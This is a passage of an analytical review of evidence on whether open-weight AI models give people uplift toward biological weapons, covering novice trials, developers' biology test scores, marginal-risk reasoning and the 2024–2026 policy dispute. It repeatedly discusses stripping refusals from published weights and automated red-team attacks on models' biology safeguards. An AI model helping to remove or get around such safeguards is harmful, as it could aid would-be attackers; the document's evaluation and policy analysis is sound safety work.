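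A single stripped model might have helped participants somewhat less than the models in the trial did. Participants could switch between three companies' models, and 60% of them uploaded images, which gpt-oss can't read. Stripping can also make a model's answers worse. But someone with a downloaded model can keep using it for years, whereas the participants had 156 hours. Active Site calls its result a snapshot of mid-2025, and today's open-weight models are probably more capable than the models available then.

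How much newer models would change the result depends on why the older ones helped so little. Hong and colleagues suggest that much laboratory skill is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would fit the fact that both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. They add that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the participants' conversations. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

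One detail from the original trial supports the second explanation. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could correct those mistakes. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial with current open-weight models could find a considerably larger effect, and the reassuring result from 2025 might not hold for long. More accurate advice would help less if people failed mainly because poor technique kept killing their cells.

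### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gain far more from models when the task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with access to models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The published figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.4.

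On SecureBio's virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people were rejecting good answers or failing to ask for them.

The sample was small for such a firm result. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, while 47 others typically did one programming task each. Models also showed no benefit on one test, a long virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without models scored slightly higher on it. Zhang and colleagues think a model would have helped with searching the literature, but having the paper made that search unnecessary. A mistake in the task's instructions makes this result harder to interpret.

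The study names only closed models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Nearly 90% of the people who used them gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. If so, a stripped model would have only a small advantage over an ordinary one on such questions. But test questions are mostly technical and neutral in tone, so the models may have had little reason to refuse, and people who gave no sign of difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard.

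### The trial nobody has run

The hackathon's stripped model, Meta's planning exercise and the laboratory trial each cover part of the missing experiment, but no study has combined them. RAND's Steph Guerra, whose team removed the safeguards from several open-weight models, says the end-to-end risk is "really hard to test".

A trial with four groups would fill most of the gap. Researchers would randomly assign participants to use the web alone or the web with one of three models: an open-weight model as released, a stripped version of the same model, or the helpful-only version of a leading closed model.

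| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Web only and released model | Uplift for someone who leaves the refusals in place |
| Web only and stripped model | Full uplift from the altered model |
| Released and stripped model | What removing refusals adds, less any damage it does |
| Stripped and closed helpful-only model | How far the open-weight model trails in people's hands |
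| Web only and closed helpful-only model | Whether the trial can detect uplift from the strongest model |
| Released and closed helpful-only model | Skill and refusals mixed together, so of little use |

If the stripped model shows no uplift, it may not help, or the tasks may be too hard for anyone to show improvement in the time allowed. A clear gain over the web with the closed helpful-only model, the strongest available, would rule out the second explanation.

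Released and stripped versions are hard to compare because harmless stand-in tasks seldom trigger refusals, so the two groups of participants would have nearly the same tool. Researchers could use a planning exercise like Meta's, with the plans kept secure. They could also train the model to refuse a harmless laboratory subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did with school maths, then strip that refusal and let people do real bench work. Artificial refusals may be easier to remove cleanly than a developer's own, so this second design would give the stripped model a slight advantage.

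If 6.6% of people finish with only the web, a trial would need about 425 people per group, or 1,700 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. An easier task would need fewer people, but a task that is too easy leaves little room for a model to help. This happened in the small pilot behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, where volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol. Counting how many steps each person completes would also give more information from the same number of people. Planning exercises are cheaper to run at this size, and Gupta and colleagues got 527 usable teams after inviting more than 7,000 people.

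Money may not be the main obstacle. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and says that adding another model is straightforward. That is true when everyone in a group can use every model, but giving each version its own group requires more participants, each of whom needs bench space for weeks.

Timing is a bigger problem for open weights. The same author proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of individual models in between, so that developers could tighten a closed model's safeguards if a trial found serious uplift. The author accepts that this wouldn't work for releases nobody can roll back. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing, and the laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, after more than a year's work by a team of four. Earlier trials of helpful-only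 closed models could provide some of the evidence, but they wouldn't show how much capability a particular model loses when someone removes its safeguards.

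## Is a release safe if it adds little to existing open models?

No trial has measured what people gain from a stripped open-weight model, and a developer about to publish can't easily wait for one. Developers often compare the new model with open models that people can already download, and publish if it adds little. Meta did this for Code World Model and Muse Glimmer, and Reflection did it for Beam. Such a comparison can show that withholding one model would make little difference, but not that releasing it is safe, because the existing models may be dangerous too and several small additions can amount to a large one. Neither company reports a biology test of a stripped or further-trained version of any of the three models.

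### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of open models should measure marginal risk, which they define as the risk open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as search engines. If a library book contains the same passage, a model that can recite it adds little. They ask six things of any study of misuse, given here with examples from biology:

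1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, such as how far the same person would get with the web.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as the checks DNA suppliers make on orders.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against whatever the models add.
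6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed that the risks of openness should be judged by how much a release raises or lowers them relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies.

Both definitions compare open models as a group with other things. A developer deciding whether to release one model compares it with the other open models. This comparison is sensible because an attacker can use those models. But it leaves out the risk that open models already pose together, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

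### Code World Model

Code World Model is a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, that Meta built for writing and reasoning about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with three open models. The table gives most of the biology scores in percent. Meta built the last two tests with outside experts, basing them on organisms that resemble dangerous ones but are much less harmful.

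| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | not given |
| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
| Human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Virology, text only | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | not given |
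| Meta's knowledge test, one right answer | 69.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 76.5 | not given |
| Meta's protocol test | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | not given |

Meta concludes that Code World Model consistently performs at or below the level of the three other models. But it beat two of them on BioLP-Bench, and its 5-point lead over Qwen3-Coder is hard to explain by the margins of error. This doesn't affect the argument much, because gpt-oss-120b beat it on every test in the table.

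Meta didn't test what someone could do by retraining the model, though it said it intended to explore such tests in future. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak, because a user without this expertise can download a version that somebody else has altered.

Removing refusals alone would probably have changed these scores very little, because the models seldom refused the questions. Even gpt-oss-120b refused only 3% to 4% of those in Meta's own tests. Training on biology might have changed the scores more, especially for a coding model, which has more biology left to learn. But someone able to do that training would have good reason to start with gpt-oss-120b, which already knows more and runs on a single processor. The marginal-risk argument is therefore fairly convincing for Code World Model, even without the missing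 test.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. It has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer. Meta's model card, reprinted in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists its scores alongside those of two models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
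| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

(The ProtocolQA scores are far above those in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, probably because Meta uses a multiple-choice version. OpenAI's version requires the model to explain the fix.)

Meta judged Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk to be "moderate or lower". It reasoned that the model is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as other models of its size and strictly less capable than larger open-weight ones. Meta reached the same rating from a separate set of tests on the obstacles that would hold back a real attacker.

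The claim about larger models is true of Kimi K3, the only larger model in the table, but less clearly true of older ones. Muse Glimmer scored 52.3% on human pathogens, about 4 points above the score Meta recorded for gpt-oss-120b, which has four times as many parameters. The difference is within the margin of error, and Meta may have used different versions of the test.

Comparing scores also doesn't account for changes in who can run a model. Muse Glimmer comes within 2 points of Kimi K3 on ProtocolQA, and a compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It adds nothing on this test compared with Kimi K3, but it adds more than 4 points compared with models that run on similar hardware. The second comparison seems more relevant to an attacker who can't afford a data centre, or who doesn't want to rent one from a company that keeps records.

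The Muse Glimmer card contains no results for a version with safeguards removed. In Reflection's tests, the model refused 77.1% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, the highest share of any of the 13 open models. A user would therefore gain more answers by removing its refusals than by removing those of the other models.

### Beam and twelve other open models

Beam is much larger, with about 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains the broadest of the three comparisons. Reflection ran Beam and twelve other open models three times on each automated test. The scores are in percent.

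| Test | Beam | Beam's rank of 13 | Best other open model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5 | 8th | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 33 |
| Specialist biology | 37.9 | 8th | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 14 |
| Virology, text only | 52.0 | joint 3rd | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 21.1 |
| Human pathogens | 61.0 | 1st | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 31 |
| DNA fragment design | 82.1 | 11th | 100 (three models) | not given |
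| DNA screening task | 27.9 | 11th | 46.2 (Kimi K3) | not given |

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". In Reflection's safety framework, this rating means, among other things, "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". A model could therefore be quite dangerous and still receive this rating if comparable open models were equally dangerous.

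Reflection also cites Beam's refusals as evidence for the rating. Beam refused 64.6% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, and only Muse Glimmer refused more. The next model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 61.3%, and no other model refused more than 35.9%. Marshall and colleagues had measured 47.1% for gpt-oss-120b on the same prompts with different grading models, so a gap of a few points may not mean much. The security company Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Beam on 50 biology scenarios, with up to 200 attempts at each, and got harmful help in fewer than half of the scenarios.

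These are respectable results for a model available only through a company's interface. They matter much less for an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and doesn't need a clever prompt to get around them. Reflection does not describe any biology tests of Beam with its refusals removed or after further training in biology.

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education, giving half of them Beam and the other half Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus used in the 2023 hackathon, and could rely only on the model. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

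The ten people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points, and the ten with Beam averaged 0.4. Eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection accepts that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

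The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group without a model, so it didn't measure uplift. Two out of ten people scored above zero, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%. And if both models kept their refusals during the trial, Beam's group may have done worse because Beam refuses more requests, and a real attacker could change those refusals.

The narrower claim, that Beam adds little to existing open models, is better supported. Without Beam, the best open-model score on human pathogens would be 60.7% instead of 61.0%, and the best scores on the other tests would be the same. The biology chapters from Meta and Reflection deal mainly with two of the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues ask for, the threat and the evidence of added risk. Neither chapter assesses how easy it would be to defend against that added risk.

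### Comparing altered models with altered models

Comparing models as released can give the wrong answer if one improves more than the other when retrained. The table gives biology test scores for a hypothetical new model and the best existing open model.

| Comparison | New model | Existing model | Apparent addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 50% | 52% | none |
| Only the new model trained on biology | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
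| Both trained on biology | 65% | 58% | 7 points |

Meta and Reflection compared models as released. Wallace and colleagues further trained only the new model, gpt-oss, before comparing it with existing models, and this method tends to overstate what a release adds. The comparison that matters is between fully trained versions of both the new and existing models, because a capable attacker would choose between those. None of these developers has made that comparison.

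Cost is part of the reason, since Reflection would have had to retrain 13 models. Casper and colleagues note that tampering tests are especially hard to run on many models because they take so much computing. A developer could save money by retraining only the two or three strongest rivals, but this would miss a weaker model that gains an unusual amount from training.

It would help if developers published such results for their own models, but few seem to. Paskov and colleagues argue that current testing practice fails to account for risks specific to open-weight models because it was developed largely around closed ones. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four of their proposed approaches. The review ended in April 2026, before the release of Muse Glimmer, but it covers many of the models that make up today's baseline. So a developer who shows that a new model is no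 worse than these is often comparing it with models whose dangers nobody has properly tested.

Testing one altered version of a model doesn't show that its release is safe either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, points out that a model can pass its tests and, after release, be turned into many variants that would have failed them. Nobody has to test those variants before people use them. Public sites host millions of models, and a substantial share are variants of a fairly small number of original releases. So even if a model adds nothing to existing open models when it is released, a later variant of it could.

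### Five small steps

Judging each release against the last would be a problem even with perfect tests. Suppose the best open model scores 50% on a reliable test of dangerous skills. If five developers then publish models in turn, and each beats the best open model at the time by three points, the top score rises to 65%.

| Release | Best open score before it | Its own score | Added to the best | Added since the start |
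|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 53% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 53% | 56% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 56% | 59% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 59% | 62% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 62% | 65% | 3 points | 15 points |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only three points, even though the models together have added fifteen. If a model becomes seriously useful to an attacker at 60%, the fourth release passes that threshold. Its developer has no reason to notice, because the model adds the same three points as each of the earlier ones.

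A stricter rule would avoid this by allowing a release only if the model doesn't outperform the best open model at all. Code World Model would pass easily. Beam would fail on human pathogens, but by a margin too small to be meaningful.

The tests aren't precise enough to enforce the stricter rule. On the human pathogens test, Meta's margins of error are 8 or 9 points either way for most models. A model that is truly three points better than the best existing one would usually look the same, so developers could follow the rule in good faith and still raise the level a little with each release.

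The baseline has risen in practice too. The best of Meta's three comparison models scored 48.1% on human pathogens, while the 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio has revised the test, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Code World Model didn't cause the rise, and Beam contributed almost nothing to it, but the rise changes which models pass. A model scoring 55% would have been about 7 points ahead of the best open model in Meta's comparison but would be 6 points behind the best in Reflection's, even though it would be equally dangerous in both cases.

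Reflection expects the trend to continue. It is already training a larger open-weight model and says it wants each release to bring open models closer to the frontier.

One fairly simple remedy is for developers to keep the baseline fixed, for instance at the best open model on a certain date, so that the fourth release in the example would show a gain of 12 points. Another is to set a level of skill at which a model counts as dangerous regardless of what else is available, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss alongside its comparison with other open models. Somebody has to choose the date or the level, though, and developers have an incentive to choose one that makes their release look safe. Another objection to both remedies is that holding back one more model may achieve nothing once other open models have passed the level.

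### If others will publish anyway

The objection is strong when applied to a single developer. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8. If an American company withheld a model of similar ability, an attacker could use one of those.

Suppose the third developer in the invented series decides not to publish. The best open score then stays at 56% until the fourth developer releases a model that scores 62%. If the releases are two months apart, the decision delays a three-point rise by two months. That is a small benefit, and the third developer gives up whatever good its model would have done.

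But all five developers can reason this way. Each is right about the effect of its own release, but together they raise the level from 50% to 65%, and it would have stayed at 50% if all five had held back. The argument is therefore a fair reason for one company to publish, but a group of companies or a government can't use it to decide whether it would be better if every company stopped.

The argument also depends on other developers acting independently. Developers learn from one another's published weights and methods, so withholding one model might delay the next. Only developers whose models are no more capable than existing open models can make the argument. A company whose model is 15 points ahead can't claim that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, although it may believe that they soon will.

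### Defenders gain too

Open models also help people defend against attacks, and a fair estimate of marginal risk has to subtract this benefit. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter to policymakers that open models "broaden defensive capability" and let people find and fix vulnerabilities, according to CBS News.

The main example is cybersecurity, where the argument is strongest. Biological defences take longer to put in place than software patches, and a better model speeds up only part of the work. Defenders in biology are also often hospitals, companies and public agencies, which a developer could vet and then give access to a closed model with fewer restrictions.

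This argument is also hard to combine with the previous one. If a new model adds almost nothing for attackers because similar models are available, the same is true for defenders. Its release could still have other advantages, such as lower cost. Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less computing to run than many models of its class. But that saving would also help attackers, and a comparison of test scores doesn't measure the benefit to either group.

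### Three baselines and three verdicts

The same release can look important or trivial depending on what one compares it with. The table applies three baselines to Beam.

| Baseline | Verdict on Beam | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The web | Probably a large gain on written problems, unproven in a laboratory | Ignores the models people already have |
| Existing open models | Almost no addition | The baseline rises and may itself be dangerous |
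| Closed models | Probably less capable than the best, but much harder to control | Depends on whether their safeguards count |

Nobody has compared people using Beam with people using only the web, so the first verdict is based on other evidence. On human pathogens, Beam scores about twice as high as experts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with closed models did far better on difficult biology problems than novices with only the web. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to assume a similar gain in practical work.

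Reflection didn't include closed models in its biology comparison. Open-weight models generally trail closed ones by some months, so Beam is probably no better at biology than the best closed models. But it may still give attackers help that closed models would refuse to give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, while a version of Beam with its safeguards removed would presumably refuse very few. This difference matters less if attackers can often get past a closed model's safeguards.

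The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer publishing one model can't affect what others have released, so existing open models are a reasonable baseline, provided the developer compares altered versions of the models. A government or group of developers setting a rule for all future releases can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but it can influence every later model. The baseline for such a rule should therefore be the best open model on the day the rule begins, and it should stay the same when better ones appear.

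## How has the evidence been used in the dispute over open weights?

People on both sides of the dispute over open weights cite studies of biological misuse, and often claim more than the studies show. Supporters of restrictions have used a model's failure to refuse questions, or a closed model's test scores, as evidence that open-weight models help people make weapons. Others have used trials that found no significant effect as evidence of no effect. In July 2024, a US government agency decided it knew too little to recommend restrictions. When the dispute intensified again in July 2026, the companies defending open weights didn't mention biology.

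### A liability law for published weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) proposed a law in their paper on the 2023 hackathon. They thought that under the rules then planned for the European Union, the developer of an open-weight model would probably not be liable if a terrorist used a version with its safeguards removed to start a pandemic. Liability would fall on whoever had removed the safeguards and published that version, and that person might be unknown.

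They wanted lawmakers to borrow from the rules for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner pays for any damage, regardless of fault. A developer who published a model's weights, or let somebody steal them, would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, such as some fraction of the deaths or economic damage from Covid-19. The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, and lawmakers could cap the total liability. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties.

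The insurance is useful because lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which models are dangerous. Insurers would charge more for a model with greater biological abilities, and nothing for one that offered no feasible path to catastrophe. Developers would have a reason to pay for thorough outside tests, since insurers would charge less for a risk they understood better.

The hackathon supports one step of this argument. It showed that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model, so a law that targets only the person who did it won't prevent much. But it gives an insurer almost no basis for setting a price. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If publishing a model raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000, a fair premium is $1 billion a year. If it raises the chance by 1 in a million, the premium is $10 million. Choosing between those figures requires an estimate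 of uplift. The hackathon had no comparison group, so it couldn't provide that estimate, and no later study has done so for stripped models. An insurer that uncertain might refuse cover, and the law would then work as a ban. The law would also be hard to enforce against Chinese developers.

Early reactions were divided, and the disagreement has hardly changed since. According to The Decoder, the geneticist Nikki Teran, who is thanked in the hackathon paper for her comments, said the radical solution was not to publish weights in the first place. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were overstating the risks and that the real danger was regulation that left a few corporations in control of AI.

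### What 1a3orn found beneath the citations

*Propaganda or Science* is mainly about a different paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023. Many people in AI policy had praised it, and its authors gave biological weapons as one reason not to release some highly capable models. 1a3orn followed its citations on biological risk to see what evidence was behind them. The table lists the main citations, as 1a3orn describes them.

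| Claim in the policy paper | Source cited | What 1a3orn found there |
|---|---|---|
| Models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | GPT-4 re-engineered some compounds that were already public |
| A tester used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it | The same report | The tester had added four specialist tools, and the result resembled a cancer drug |
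| Claude 2 showed significant potential for biosecurity risk | A blog post by Anthropic | A judgement that the effects were "likely small today" but growing, with no data |
| Models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to get | A paper comparing language models with biological design tools | No experiment, and doubt about whether models teach better than search engines |
| Models could help with dangerous virology | The 2023 classroom exercise with students | No comparison with a search engine |

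The classroom exercise matters most because other policy papers also rely on it. 1a3orn quotes a Center for AI Safety paper that cites the exercise to support the claim that AI will increase the number of people who could commit bioterrorism. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show an increase.

Anthropic's statements are harder to assess. The company had run tests with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours, so its judgement presumably had some basis, but nobody outside could check it. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the company declined to comment further on its findings. 1a3orn considered the company's statements "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy, which seems about right.

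1a3orn's essay overstates what the policy paper recommends, though, by describing it as an argument for banning powerful open models. Commenters pointed to a footnote in the paper where the authors say they don't claim that existing models are too risky, only that developers should assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back. It takes much less evidence to justify requiring developers to test models before publishing them than to justify a ban.

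Each side in the comments also accused the other of confusing claims about current models with claims about future ones. One commenter complained that open-source advocates keep rebutting a claim about current models that nobody serious makes. Another replied that one of the hackathon study's authors had said that week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

1a3orn also pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded much of this work, including the hackathon. The funding doesn't show whether the foundation wanted the truth and got badly designed experiments, or wanted support for a policy it already favoured. But the essay's sharpest complaint, that none of this research could have produced a result in favour of open models, no longer describes the field. RAND, OpenAI, Meta, and Hong and colleagues have since published trials with control groups, and none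 of the four found significant uplift on its main measure.

### Why NTIA recommended no restrictions

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. The report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", and to monitor the risks so that it could act later.

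Most of the biological evidence in NTIA's report is in one chapter, *Public Safety*. The agency accepts that open weights could make misuse easier, because more people can get them and pass on altered copies. But it says it is unclear how much they add to what closed models and search engines already provide, and notes that an attacker would still have to make the biological agent in a laboratory. It also asserts that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" beyond the information on the internet.

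The footnote to that sentence cites no study that supports it, only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The obvious study to cite was the RAND planning exercise with 15 teams, which NTIA cites five times elsewhere in the chapter, on points ranging from the fine-tuning of open models on specialist data to the need for laboratory equipment.

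Citing the RAND exercise would not have supported NTIA's claim, because the exercise was small and tested only models from 2023. NTIA could accurately have written that RAND found no significant uplift. Instead it made a claim about every model available a year later, treating a failure to find an effect as proof that no effect exists. Anyone who cites the RAND result as evidence about today's models makes the same mistake, using models that are now three years old.

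NTIA had stronger evidence about models of DNA and proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told the agency that less than a month after the release of Evo, a DNA model, someone had fine-tuned the model on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". The later experiments with Evo 2 and with protein models largely support this conclusion.

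NTIA's recommendation doesn't depend on the overconfident sentence. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be, so it defaulted to letting developers publish weights. It reasoned that restrictions would make it harder for researchers to study the models and collect the missing evidence, and that models from other countries would remain available whatever the US did. But someone who wants proof of safety before an irreversible step like releasing weights could accept nearly all of NTIA's facts and still recommend restrictions.

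NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had already built or released a dangerous model. It proposed testing closed models for early warning of what open models would later be able to do, and tracking the lag between the two. CAISI, which is part of the same department, now does this for general ability and hacking. It doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the lag for biology, although biological misuse was one of the main dangers NTIA was asked to consider.

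### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Soon afterwards the press reported that some officials in the Trump administration wanted to limit the use of Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

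On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune), 77 three days later (PPC Land), and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Most of the letter is about competition, cost and control over one's own data. The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond with a cybersecurity argument that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them too.

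The companies never mention biology. NTIA's chapter had the same gap two years earlier. Its section on the benefits of open weights for public safety covers cyber defence, safety research and auditing but gives no example of defence against a disease. The argument from software might hold for some biological work, such as designing vaccines or spotting an outbreak early, but that would need its own argument, which the companies don't give.

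Several signatories had already studied biological risks. Meta, OpenAI and Reflection have each published biology tests of their own open-weight models, and EleutherAI helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering biological texts. They probably didn't raise biology because the proposed restrictions were about China and competition, and the companies answered on those terms.

In the letter, the companies say they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is workable for hacking, because attacks are common and evidence builds up. But if a government adopted it for biological weapons, the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

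### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout. Some people accused the company, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. (Many of the signatories also stand to gain, since they sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban.

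He agrees with much of the letter and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also argues that the restrictions then under discussion, which would stop American businesses from using Chinese models, would do nothing to prevent a biological attack, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems plainly right, and a ban on business use would have little to do with the risk that the studies of stripped models measure.

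Amodei disagrees with the companies about defence. He worries that in biology, sufficiently capable models may let attackers quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. It is well established that defence is slow, but the fast attack he describes is a forecast about future models, and no published trial has shown a model helping nearly that much.

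He made a similar forecast in 2023, in testimony to Congress that *Propaganda or Science* quotes. He said there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. That time has passed, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the forecast was too early for novices. Nobody has published a comparable trial with trained biologists.

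Despite his forecast, Amodei says that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. This is a sensible proposal and would produce some of the evidence that the dispute lacks, but a mandatory test needs a pass mark. The biology tests that developers can run in a few weeks measure what a model knows, and nobody has established what score corresponds to a dangerous amount of help. For open-weight models, the tests would also have to cover versions that have had their safeguards removed or been trained further, which few developers now test.

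Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it has the same interest in doing so. An Indo-Pacific policy brief from Pacific Forum also argues that both countries would benefit from managing the biological risks of open-weight models together.

### Arguments that borrow results from closed models

Results can change meaning when people reuse them, as in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 policy proposal. It sets out four classes of measure that the US could take against Chinese open-weight models, most of them only if the government first finds that the models pose an unacceptable risk. As evidence that AI is reducing the need for expertise, the proposal cites the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 beat most experts, and an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance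 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon.

Both are closed models, so the argument also depends on open-weight models having caught up in biology, or doing so soon. The first result is a test score for a model working alone, and the author accepts that such scores haven't yet translated cleanly into guidance for making a weapon from start to finish. The second result comes from a comparison of people, but Anthropic ran that trial itself, and a reader who sees only the figure of 2.53 wouldn't know that the independent laboratory trial found no benefit on its main measure.

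The author opens with an illegal biological laboratory that police and the FBI raided in Las Vegas in January 2026. The case shows that a dangerous laboratory can escape notice for years, but the author doesn't link any AI model to the laboratory.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same o3 result, but alongside studies of people, and it warns about the limits of those studies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is less careful. Under a heading that states that AI lowers barriers to bioterrorism, it cites AI systems without safeguards that outscore experts on virology tests. Those scores are evidence of knowledge, which lowers barriers only for people who were held back by a lack of it.

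The usual evidence that a lack of knowledge has held back would-be attackers is the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult had money and motivation but failed to make biological weapons, partly because of gaps in its scientists' knowledge. Both of these works cite the case, as does one of the papers that 1a3orn traced. It is a fair reason to think that advice could sometimes matter, but it involves only one group from the 1990s, whose lead scientist was a virologist with a doctorate, and nobody knows whether a model would have fixed everything else that went wrong.

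*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on when to release open weights, cites Anthropic's admission that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The paper uses this admission to argue that tests are better at raising alarms than at giving assurance. The admission supports that argument, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 gives such help, still less that an open-weight model does.

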